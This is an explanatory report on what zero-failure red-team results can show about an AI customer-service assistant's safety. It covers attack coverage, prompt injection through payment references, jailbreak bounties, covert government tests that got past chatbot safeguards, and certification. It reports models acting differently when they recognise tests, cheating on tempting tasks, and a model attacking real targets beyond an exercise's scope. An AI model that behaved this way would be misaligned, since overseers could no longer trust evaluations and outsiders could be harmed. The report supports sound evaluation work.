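It is easy to overestimate what 50 samples show about a large set. There are about nine billion ways to choose five of 100 questions and put them in order. If all these sequences were equally likely and each either always failed or never did, an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate would allow up to about 640 million of them to fail.

The bank could use C3LLM on its assistant, because the method needs only the assistant's replies. *BEAVER* (2025) combines proof and sampling differently. For each prompt, it calculates guaranteed limits on the chance of a forbidden output, such as a leaked email address, instead of estimating that chance from sampled replies. It then uses 300 random prompts per task to bound the share of risky prompts in a defined population. This second bound is statistical because it relies on a sample of prompts.

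### Building a guarantee turn by turn

Liu and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for the worst attacker in a defined class. They group conversations into "modes", which improves on multiplying together the chances of safety at each turn.

Their program converts the conversation up to each turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorts 500 safe conversations into clusters, called modes. For each mode, it estimates the lowest chance that a conversation will stay safe and in that mode for another turn. It makes a similar estimate for moves between modes, then multiplies the chances along the worst possible route. If a 20-turn conversation has at least a 90% chance of staying safe at each turn, multiplying those chances guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe throughout. If the chance within a mode is at least 98%, and the conversation changes mode only three times,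 with a 70% chance of safety each time, the guarantee rises to 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%.

A further assumption, called safety persistence, can raise the figure again. It requires that at every turn, with at least some fixed probability, the conversation stays safe and keeps at least a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. Liu and colleagues prove that some such structure is necessary to improve on simple multiplication. If each reply were safe or unsafe independently at random, no method could guarantee a higher figure.

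The resulting guarantees are too weak for the bank's purpose. GPT-4o's certified chance of staying safe was at least 55% over five turns and at least 32% over ten. Under a scripted escalating attack, the model stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and 62% of ten-turn trials, but this is a weak check on the guarantees because limits that low are easy to exceed.

A larger sample would help only up to a point. To guarantee a 99% chance of safety over twelve turns by multiplying the chances of safety at each turn, the bank would need a failure rate below about 0.084% at every turn. Showing this would take about 3,600 samples with no failures, if the rate were the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues used 100 samples per mode, which would guarantee only about a 70% chance of safety over twelve turns even if none of the 100 failed.

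The theorem also requires several conditions, and outsiders can verify few of them on a commercial model.

| Condition | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|
| Every message is within five character edits of a reference message | Yes, by comparing the texts, but ordinary customers and attackers won't keep to it |
| The modes cover every safe conversation | Only in part, by looking for conversations that fall outside |
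| The list of numbers captures everything that affects the next reply | No, because the model reads the full text |
| The estimated chances of safety are the lowest possible | No, because sampling can miss the worst case |
| Safety persists for every safe conversation and every permitted attacker | No, for the same reason |

The coverage condition looks doubtful even in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They drew each mode's boundary to include 90% of the conversations in its cluster, so the other 10% fall outside that mode and may not belong to any other.

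A more fundamental problem is that random sampling can miss the worst case. Suppose one permitted message in 1,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do. A random sample of 100 messages has a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the estimated chance of safety is 100%. But the true chance is zero against an attacker who knows that message. Liu and colleagues offer other conditions that would establish persistence without sampling, but acknowledge that these give no useful bound in many practical settings.

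### Why attackers outside the set are not covered

The certificates in this section support these claims:

| Certificate | What it bounds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| C3LLM | The chance of failure in a random conversation from one stated process | Other questions, and attackers who choose among the listed questions differently |
| *BEAVER* | The share of risky prompts in one stated population | Prompts from elsewhere, and attackers who seek out the risky ones |
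| Liu and colleagues' theorem | The chance of staying safe against any attacker who makes only small character edits | Attackers who write new messages |

For certificates based on random sampling, a simple calculation shows how quickly the protection runs out. If an attacker uses no conversation more than *w* times as often as the stated process does, then

attacker's success rate ≤ *w* × certified upper limit

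With an upper limit of 7.1%, the certificate doesn't rule out that an attacker who favours some conversations by a factor of 15 succeeds every time. An attacker who always sends the same one of nine billion equally likely conversations favours it by a factor of nine billion. If the conversation isn't in the set, the stated process never produces it, so no value of *w* is large enough.

The attacker who wanted to know the neighbour's salary date would probably fall outside all of these sets. The bank could add that attacker's messages to a C3LLM list, but the next attacker might send different ones.

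A defined set gives real protection if the product enforces it. Suppose the bank replaced free text with a menu of 100 fixed questions and started a new session after each answer. Attackers could still pick the most dangerous question, but they couldn't write their own or build on an earlier reply. The bank could then test every question separately. If each question produced 2,995 independent replies with no severe failures, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence that no question has a severe failure rate above 0.1%.

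## What can differ between the test and production

The bank's customers can type whatever they like, so the bank can't use a fixed menu to make real conversations match its test. After release, attackers will write messages unlike any in the 600 campaigns, and the assistant may change. The bound of 0.50% applies to production only if the bank can limit how much these differences affect the failure rate.

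### When a clean test sets no limit

Suppose the assistant always fails when an attacker writes in Welsh and never fails otherwise:

```
Test:        1 campaign in 10,000 is in Welsh  →  failure rate 0.01%
Production:  9 attacks in 10 are in Welsh      →  failure rate 90%
```

A test of 600 campaigns drawn from the first mix has a 94% chance of finishing without a failure. The bound of 0.50% would be correct for that mix, but the rate in production would be 180 times higher. Kaur makes the general point that all the failures could occur in conversations that the test almost never includes but users have almost all the time. Without an assumption linking the two mixes, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in production.

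As with the certificates based on random sampling, one possible link is a cap on how much more common any kind of attack is in production. A cap of three would limit the failure rate to 1.5%. No cap covers the kinds of attack that the test left out. If those make up a share u of real attacks, and the rest have the same mix as the test, then

failure rate in production ≤ (1 − u) × 0.50% + u

The limit is about 1.5% when u is 1% and about 10.5% when u is 10%. In the second case, another 600 campaigns of the kinds already tested, all without a failure, would lower the limit only to about 10.2%, so the bank gains more by looking for the kinds it left out.

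Kaur compared two standard test sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison used two measures of similarity, one based on the words in the texts and the other on numerical representations of their meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model can pass both without being tested on anything like ordinary use.

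This comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. A list of harmful requests should differ from ordinary chat, and it could still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The bank can start with its own logs from the previous release and check whether its scenarios cover each kind of request that the assistant refused or a filter blocked. The logs won't identify attacks that succeeded unnoticed.

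### Tools, memory and retrieved documents

In the test, the assistant looks up invented accounts, and the testers wrote every word in them. In production, it also reads text from outsiders, such as the reference someone types when sending a payment. An attacker could put an instruction there and wait for the account holder to ask about recent payments. The attacker in the bank's test only sends messages as a customer, so none of the 600 campaigns includes this attack.

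To find such omissions, the bank should list every tool the assistant can use in production and every source of text it reads, then mark the ones missing from the test. The bank can add campaigns in which the attacker controls an outside source. If the released assistant remembers earlier chats, some campaigns should also run across several chats.

An assistant's tools determine which failures are possible. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the same exercise could not have harmed outsiders.

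### Filters in only one setting

AISI had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. A test without filters will usually find more failures than would occur in production, so finding none is stronger evidence. Testing with a filter that some users won't have is a more dangerous mistake.

According to HEAL Security, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that pass high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If a test of Fable 5 finds no failures, that is evidence about the classifiers and Opus 4.8 as well as the shared model, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would do as well.

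The bank could have the same problem if its website uses a filter that its phone app lacks. To check, it can write a harmless dummy message for each filter to block, send these messages through every route open to customers, and read the logs to see which filters acted. Production may also have defences that the test lacks, such as a fraud team that suspends accounts. The bank can leave those out of the test and treat its result as cautious.

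### Languages and conversation length

If every campaign was in English, attacks in other languages belong in the share u. The bank can use its logs to find out which languages customers use, then have native speakers check translated scenarios. Completing 299 independent campaigns in one language without a failure would support a limit of 1% for that language. For languages few customers use, it may be cheaper to have the assistant hand the conversation to staff.

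The campaigns also stopped at twelve turns, so the claim doesn't cover an attack that succeeds at turn 40. The bank can make production match the test by closing every chat after twelve turns, though attackers could still open a new one. If it allows longer chats, it should run some campaigns to the maximum length allowed.

### Silent updates

The bank froze the assistant during the test, but its supplier may later change the model or filters without telling anyone. A newer version isn't always safer. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch. In Anthropic's safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Changes can also come quickly. Anthropic added a note to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after their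 release, explaining that the original text described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

The bank should ask its supplier for a version that won't change and log the version identifier with every reply. It also needs a check that doesn't rely on the supplier. Severe failures are too rare to track from day to day, but the bank can regularly resend its 400 harmless requests that resemble attacks. If the share the assistant completes falls from 95% to 90%, something has probably changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an update might affect only the replies to attacks.

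### Attackers who choose the weakest point

The bank divided its campaigns equally among scenarios, strategies and customer types. An attacker who learns that one scenario is weak can use nothing else, and the bank ran only 15 campaigns on each scenario. The more an attacker knows, the less the clean test rules out:

| What the attacker can choose | Campaigns behind each choice | Upper bound on success |
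|---|---|---|
| Nothing; attacks follow the bank's mix | 600 | 0.50% |
| The weakest customer type | 200 | 1.5% |
| The best strategy | 120 | 2.5% |
| The weakest scenario | 15 | 18% |
| The weakest scenario and the best strategy for it | 3 | 63% |

These bounds assume independent campaigns and cover only the scenarios and strategies in the test. They all hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, because a test with no failures limits the total expected number of failures across all scenarios to about three. If the bank is especially worried about a few scenarios, it can run 299 campaigns on each and, if there are still no failures, lower those bounds to 1%.

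Attackers also share what works, so one published technique can sharply raise the success rate even though the assistant hasn't changed. Before release, the bank can try published jailbreaks and hire experts to search for new ones. After release, it also has to test new techniques as they appear, because no earlier test can include a technique that nobody had found yet.

### Targets that recognise a test

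A model may notice that someone is testing it and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same figure.

The model can consider the possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that this made it behave better in the test or that it behaves worse in production. Mythos 5.2 might consider the same possibility in many real conversations, in which case doing so wouldn't distinguish a test from production. But testers can no longer assume that the model mistook their test for real use.

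At worst, recognition could make most of a test worthless. Suppose the bank's assistant recognised 96% of the campaigns, behaved well in those only because it had recognised them, and never suspects a test in production. Only the other 24 campaigns would be evidence about production, and the bound would be 11.7%. If the assistant recognised every campaign, the test would give no bound. Running more campaigns wouldn't help, as Kaur argues, because a single policy of behaving well under test would determine every result.

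Evidence about how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in similar production work. All six did worse in the evaluations, so these tests understated how safe the models were in use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

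A small experiment found a change in the more worrying direction, with models behaving better when told they were being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used one task. The result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding if the line worked by hinting at what the benchmark measured.

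A model that thinks nothing is real may also take more risks. To investigate the hacking incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

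Developers don't always publish enough to show the size of the effect. Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This measure is stricter than AISI's, which counts runs where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. But Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

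The bank can measure the effect on its own assistant by running matched campaigns with and without clues that real attacks lack, such as test customers who all joined on the same day. Suspicious messages don't count as clues here, because real attackers send them too. The bank should use its deliberately faulty copies, which fail often, because the comparison would show nothing if neither set of campaigns produced a failure. Fifty independent campaigns of each kind would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 57% to 53% would take about 2,400 of each.

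### The 2025 classifier bounty

In early 2025, Anthropic reported on a bug bounty that offered outsiders money to find flaws in classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. That February, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

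The second result doesn't contradict the first. If each participant counts as one independent trial, 0 successes out of 183 gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would find a universal jailbreak. The share in the public demonstration was 0.3%, and at that rate there would be a 58% chance that none of 183 people found one. Anthropic had also redesigned the classifiers before the demonstration to refuse fewer harmless requests, so the demonstration can't show whether the jailbreak appeared because more people were looking or because the newer version was easier to break.

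### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

According to HEAL Security, Anthropic claimed before releasing Fable 5 on 9 June that outsiders had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bounty testing. This did not rule out narrower jailbreaks, so it was not a report of zero failures. Anthropic also said it suspected that no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

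Others soon reported jailbreaks of Fable 5. On release day, the jailbreak bounty company 0DIN tried its catalogue of known techniques on the model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. 0DIN also sells a scanner for such tests, so it has a commercial interest in finding failures. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also claimed a jailbreak shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was real.

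On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate customers by citizenship, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the government reportedly imposed the ban because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Hall instead blames a jailbreak published by the hacker Pliny the Liberator. The government's letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

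Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If that is right, it would get the lowest grade, CJS-0, on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted. The government, however, considered the jailbreak serious enough to restrict both models. More testing could not have settled this dispute without agreement on how to judge severity.

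Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts. The bounty result and 0DIN's count apply to the June version, which lacked this system, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's later finding of no universal jailbreak.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested chatbots already in public use. In spring 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November. Two plans were for bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. GAO checked them through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but GAO found that the chatbots could assemble it within hours instead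 of weeks or months.

The safeguards responded in all four tests, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them each time with common techniques. Counting refusals would therefore have recorded successful defences in every test, even though the safeguards ultimately failed.

GAO chose the four platforms because people used them most, and randomly assigned each one to a scenario (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). It therefore didn't pick products for being weak. But one scenario per platform isn't enough to rank them, and the results don't give a success rate for ordinary attackers. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The results also don't contradict a developer's claim that testers found no universal jailbreak, because GAO got the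 plans without one.

The bank could run a covert test of its own after a limited release. A hired team would use ordinary customer accounts and try to extract information from other accounts whose holders had agreed to take part. The staff who run the assistant wouldn't know when the test was happening. The team would test against the real tools, memory, filters and model version, with fewer clues that it was a test.

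## Writing up a zero-failure result

Most people who rely on the bank's test, such as its directors or a regulator, will read a paragraph about it and never see a transcript. The words "no severe failures" could describe a demanding test or one in which the attacker never attempted an attack, so the write-up has to let readers tell which it was.

### What readers need

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries. A laboratory would complete it for each model and each category of harm before using a result in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The entries cover the harm, the procedure, the counts, the bounds and the attacker's success rates against unsafe and safe targets. The template has no entries for the target's exact version, the attacker's budget, the judge's sensitivity or the date. The bank can use a shorter list that includes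 these.

| What to report | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Target version | Release 4.2, including its instructions, tools, memory and filters |
| Attacker and budget | Automated, with an ordinary customer's access, 12 turns and no memory between campaigns |
| Severe failure | Disclosing or confirming anything about another customer's account, or changing an account without authority |
| Trial unit | One campaign |
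| Campaigns and failures | 600 and 0, with 15 campaigns on each of 40 scenarios |
| Judge sensitivity | Caught 80 of 100 known failures |
| Positive control | Failures found in all three deliberately faulty copies, in 14, 17 and 5 of 20 campaigns |
| Correlation assumed | ρ = 0.1, estimated from practice scenarios |
| Upper bound | About 1.5% at 95% confidence (0.50% before corrections) |
| Exclusions | Attackers who learn between chats, text from outside sources, other languages, longer chats |
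| Dates | 9 to 13 November 2026 |

Some entries affect the result much more than others. A judge sensitivity of 0.8 raises the bound by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.1 multiplies it by 2.4. Counting turns instead of campaigns would make the bound about twelve times too low. But changing the attacker can raise the success rate from zero to above 50%, as it did in the test with the scientific conference. The description of the attacker and the positive control therefore matter most, although neither appears in the formula. The trial unit is the next most important, because readers can't calculate a bound without it.

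Laboratories already hold the counts the template requires, but not the attacker's success rate against a safe model or the correlation after a clean run, although Kaur writes that they hold all the required data. The template also requires a measure of how far the test differs from each part of real use, including real attacks, which few testers can observe. If the bank can't fill in an entry, it should write "unknown" instead of leaving it out.

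Two of Kaur's entries are worth adding when the harm is very rare. The first is the strongest claim the design supports, which may be only an upper bound. The second is whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the laboratory to admit that clean results can't rule it out and to name the other evidence it relies on.

### Nine developer disclosures

Developers have often left out even the counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, probably the Claude 2 figure of 4 prompts in 328. None of the documents described how related the trials were, which readers need to know to interpret such a rate.

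Kaur calls this review preliminary, and the newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025. More recent reports contain more numbers, but their summaries don't always match those numbers.

### How recent reports word their results

"We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak," Anthropic wrote about Claude Fable 5.1 in a system card dated 1 September 2026. Such a jailbreak could still exist, and Anthropic adds later that it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The statement also covers only "critical" jailbreaks. Anthropic's example of one is easy to find and turn into an attack, works on many tasks, and affects a model that adds a lot to attackers' abilities. The statement would still be true if testers had found a dozen serious jailbreaks that were hard to discover. It appears in the executive summary, about 50 pages before the explanation of "critical".

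The evidence includes roughly 74 hours of attacks by a contractor, Trajectory Labs, which sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy permitted the model's actions in all 11. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each acceptable. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit with the help of a weaker model.

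None of this contradicts the sentence about critical jailbreaks. However, counting every exploit Fable 5.1 contributed to would give four failures, and Anthropic, which chose the narrower definition, also makes the model. Anthropic described all 11 cases, so readers can disagree with its choice. But they can't tell how likely the contractor was to find a critical jailbreak if one existed, because Anthropic doesn't report the contractor's success rate against a model known to have one.

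The same card reports a 0.0% success rate, after 15 attempts, for prompt injection against Fable 5.1's use of tools. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. This figure is harder to interpret because it comes without a count, so it could mean no successes or any rate that rounds to zero. Anthropic does give counts for the benchmark as a whole: 1 break in 1,653 runs that a fallback model handled, and 4 in 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Readers could have calculated a bound from similar counts for tool use.

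FAR.AI worded one result in several ways. In the summary of their leaderboard report, Timm and colleagues wrote that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 "did not fail in testing here", and added that this didn't guarantee security. In the conclusion, they called the two models "robust to all jailbreaks tested". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the two models "held".

All three wordings are broader than the data. The researchers found that none of 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak. An attack that worked on three of the first eight requests in a domain was not tested further in that domain, so it could not count against the model. Timm and colleagues also report that expert guidance raised the average success rate for every model, so some requests probably got through even on these two, unless the judge's false alarms explain the increase. The best wording is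 in the results section, which gives both the outcome and the method: the two models "yielded no universal jailbreaks in any domain under either search strategy". The report also gives the test dates, the models' settings, the judge's error rates and the decision to leave out adaptive attacks.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) shows how much the target's version can matter. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested whether the model would help someone get around the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that "refused every request on the task". Both variants used the same underlying model, so a report that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have given either result.

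SecureBio's wording describes what happened and makes no prediction, but "every request" should be accompanied by the number of requests. If the requests were independent, 50 refusals out of 50 would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the share that the model would answer, and 500 out of 500 would give 0.60%. The perfect score also came from repeating a benchmark after a repair, so it is better evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported fault than that the model would refuse new kinds of request.

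### The bank's finished report

With a correlation of 0.1, the bank's bound is 1.19%, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 raises it to about 1.5%. The bank therefore missed its target of less than 1% even though it found no severe failures, and its report has to include both facts.

> Between 9 and 13 November 2026, we tested release 4.2 of our customer-service assistant, connected to invented accounts. An automated attacker with an ordinary customer's access ran 600 campaigns of up to 12 turns, 15 on each of 40 scenarios, and kept no memory between campaigns. It used five starting strategies equally often. Our judge flagged no severe failures, which we had defined beforehand as disclosing or confirming anything about another customer's account, or changing an account without the holder's authority. In separate checks, the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures. We also planted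 a fault in each of three copies of the assistant, and the same attacker and judge found failures in all three. The assistant completed 388 of 400 legitimate requests. If the outcomes of campaigns on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1 and the judge catches 80% of failures, we have 95% confidence that this attacker would succeed in at most about 1.5% of such campaigns. This does not meet our target of less than 1%. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit would be 3.2%. We did not test attackers who learn from one chat to the next, attacks hidden in text from outside sources, languages other than English or chats of more than 12 turns. We do not know whether the assistant recognised the test. We began no other test of this release.

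With the same judge and the beta-binomial model, the preferred model in Kaur's template, the bound would be 1.02%, also above the target. The bank leads with the higher figure, 1.5%, because it can't tell from 600 zeros which model is right. But even that figure assumes the judge's sensitivity is exactly 0.8. The sensitivity was estimated from a check on 100 known failures, and allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate would raise the bound to about 2.1%.

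The missed target belongs in the same paragraph as the zero-failure result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, criticised Anthropic for reporting declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The bank can also say what it will do next. If it runs 15 campaigns on each of 20 new scenarios and still sees no failures, the bound will fall from 1.5% to just under 1%.

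Shorter versions of the bank's result can easily go wrong, in either direction.

| Wording | Error |
|---|---|
| "The test shows that our assistant is safe from multi-turn attacks." | Claims too much. The bank tested one attacker, and even that attacker might succeed in one campaign in 67. |
| "The assistant resisted 7,200 attacks, so fewer than 0.05% succeed." | Claims too much. The 7,200 turns made up only 600 campaigns, and the stated limit is about 30 times too low. |
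| "There is a 95% chance that fewer than 1.5% of attacks on our customers' accounts will succeed." | Claims too much. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability for this assistant, and real attackers may use methods that the bank didn't test. |
| "Finding no failures tells us nothing about the assistant's security." | Claims too little. If this attacker could succeed in 5% of campaigns, the chance of a clean test would be less than one in 10,000 under the bank's assumptions. |

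### What to withhold, and how outsiders can check

Even with no successful attacks, a test's records can help an attacker. The transcripts show which approaches came closest, and the results of the judge check show which kinds of failure the judge tends to miss. The bank can describe its attack strategies by their structure, publish the number of campaigns for each and keep the messages private.

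The exclusions are harder to handle, because attackers can learn from them what the bank didn't test. The bank should publish them anyway, since readers would otherwise assume the test covered more than it did. It can describe them in general terms, such as "text from outside sources", without naming the field where a payer could type an instruction. It should also test the most dangerous gaps before publishing the list.

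FAR.AI released its overall results but removed operational details about successful jailbreaks. It gave the developers an unredacted version before publication and offers that version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so they don't end up in models' training data. It publishes the results, methods and a log of changes, and invites readers to report errors.

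Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. Researchers at Simula could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card, because these depended on internal tools, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices across the industry.

Outside reviewers can still check the bank's work if they see the full records in confidence. They can recalculate the bound and judge their own random sample of transcripts without seeing the bank's verdicts. They can also slip their own known failures into the judge's queue, or prepare a faulty copy of the assistant and see whether the bank's procedure finds the fault. This last check is especially useful because it doesn't rely on faults the bank thought of.

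The reviewers also need to know that the bank didn't rewrite its plan after seeing the results. Before the first campaign, the bank can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that anyone with the file can recalculate and that changes if somebody edits the file. The plan can stay private until a reviewer checks it against the hash.

Reviewers should be independent enough to criticise the test's design as well as its arithmetic. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions on getting the best performance from OpenAI's models but kept control of its own methods. It also reviewed its assessment against AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent evaluations. Kaur thinks independent evaluators are most useful for judging whether a test's size and coverage support the claim its owner wants to make. The bank should name its reviewers, disclose who paid them and publish any objections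 it didn't resolve.

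## What certification for production requires beyond a zero-failure result

The bank's report to its directors describes how one release performed against one attacker over five days in November. The directors still have to decide whether that performance is good enough for production, and somebody has to make sure it stays good enough after deployment. In many industries, an outside body judges the product and issues a certificate.

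### What a certifier needs

A zero-failure result supplies only part of what a certifier needs.

| What the certifier needs | What the bank's test supplies |
|---|---|
| A defined system and use | Most of it. The report identifies release 4.2 and an ordinary customer's access, but production adds text from outsiders, longer chats and other languages. |
| A standard with pass criteria | Only the bank's own target of 1%, which the result missed |
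| An authorised and independent assessor | None. The bank designed, ran and judged the test. |
| Control of changes | Five days of it. The bank froze the assistant only for the test. |
| Duties after release | None |

The biggest gap is the lack of a standard for how often attacks may succeed. The bank chose the 1% limit itself, and no regulator has agreed that one successful attack in 100 is tolerable.

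A standard also has to say what happens when a test finds no failures but is too small to justify certification. Under the rules that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study, an evaluator may only rarely certify a system whose risk is too high, but may answer "unresolved" about a safe one. "Unresolved" is the right verdict on the bank's test, because the test found no failures but could not support a limit lower than about 1.5%, and either "pass" or "fail" would misdescribe that result.

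### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. This assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers do the assessment themselves for most of the uses the Act lists. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider that hasn't fully applied the relevant standards must use a notified body, an independent assessor that national authorities have approved. AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product.

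Answering questions about accounts isn't on the high-risk list. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that evaluating people's creditworthiness is on it, so the assistant would become high-risk if it also did that. Even then, the bank would assess its own system and sign its own declaration, with no certificate from an outsider.

Where a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, and can demand more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways to check compliance. Its certificate identifies the provider and the system and gives the conclusions and any conditions, but the annex doesn't require it to state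 a failure rate. A zero-failure result would therefore be only part of the evidence, and the notified body could question it or repeat the tests.

The provider must also tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. The body's periodic audits can include further tests. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. If a supplier can change an assistant's filters in a day, the duty to report changes matters far more than the expiry date.

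These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, in part, it states, because technical standards were late. Systems of a type already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without an assessment until their design changes significantly.

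These harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into detailed ones, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had only one such standard in place. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the reference for this standard, EN 18286, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It covers how an organisation works and leaves the behaviour of particular systems to other standards.

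The draft closest to the bank's problem is a cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. It is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a stated goal concerning a vulnerability. Its listing gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. It went out for comment in May 2026, as did another CEN-CENELEC draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026). Because these documents will largely determine what counts as passing, it matters who writes them and how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in late November for more openness about the process.

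### Certifying a management system or an agent

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. An independent certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if its management system, within a given scope, meets the standard. The bank could earn a certificate and still release an assistant that fails often, although a well-run management system should make that less likely.

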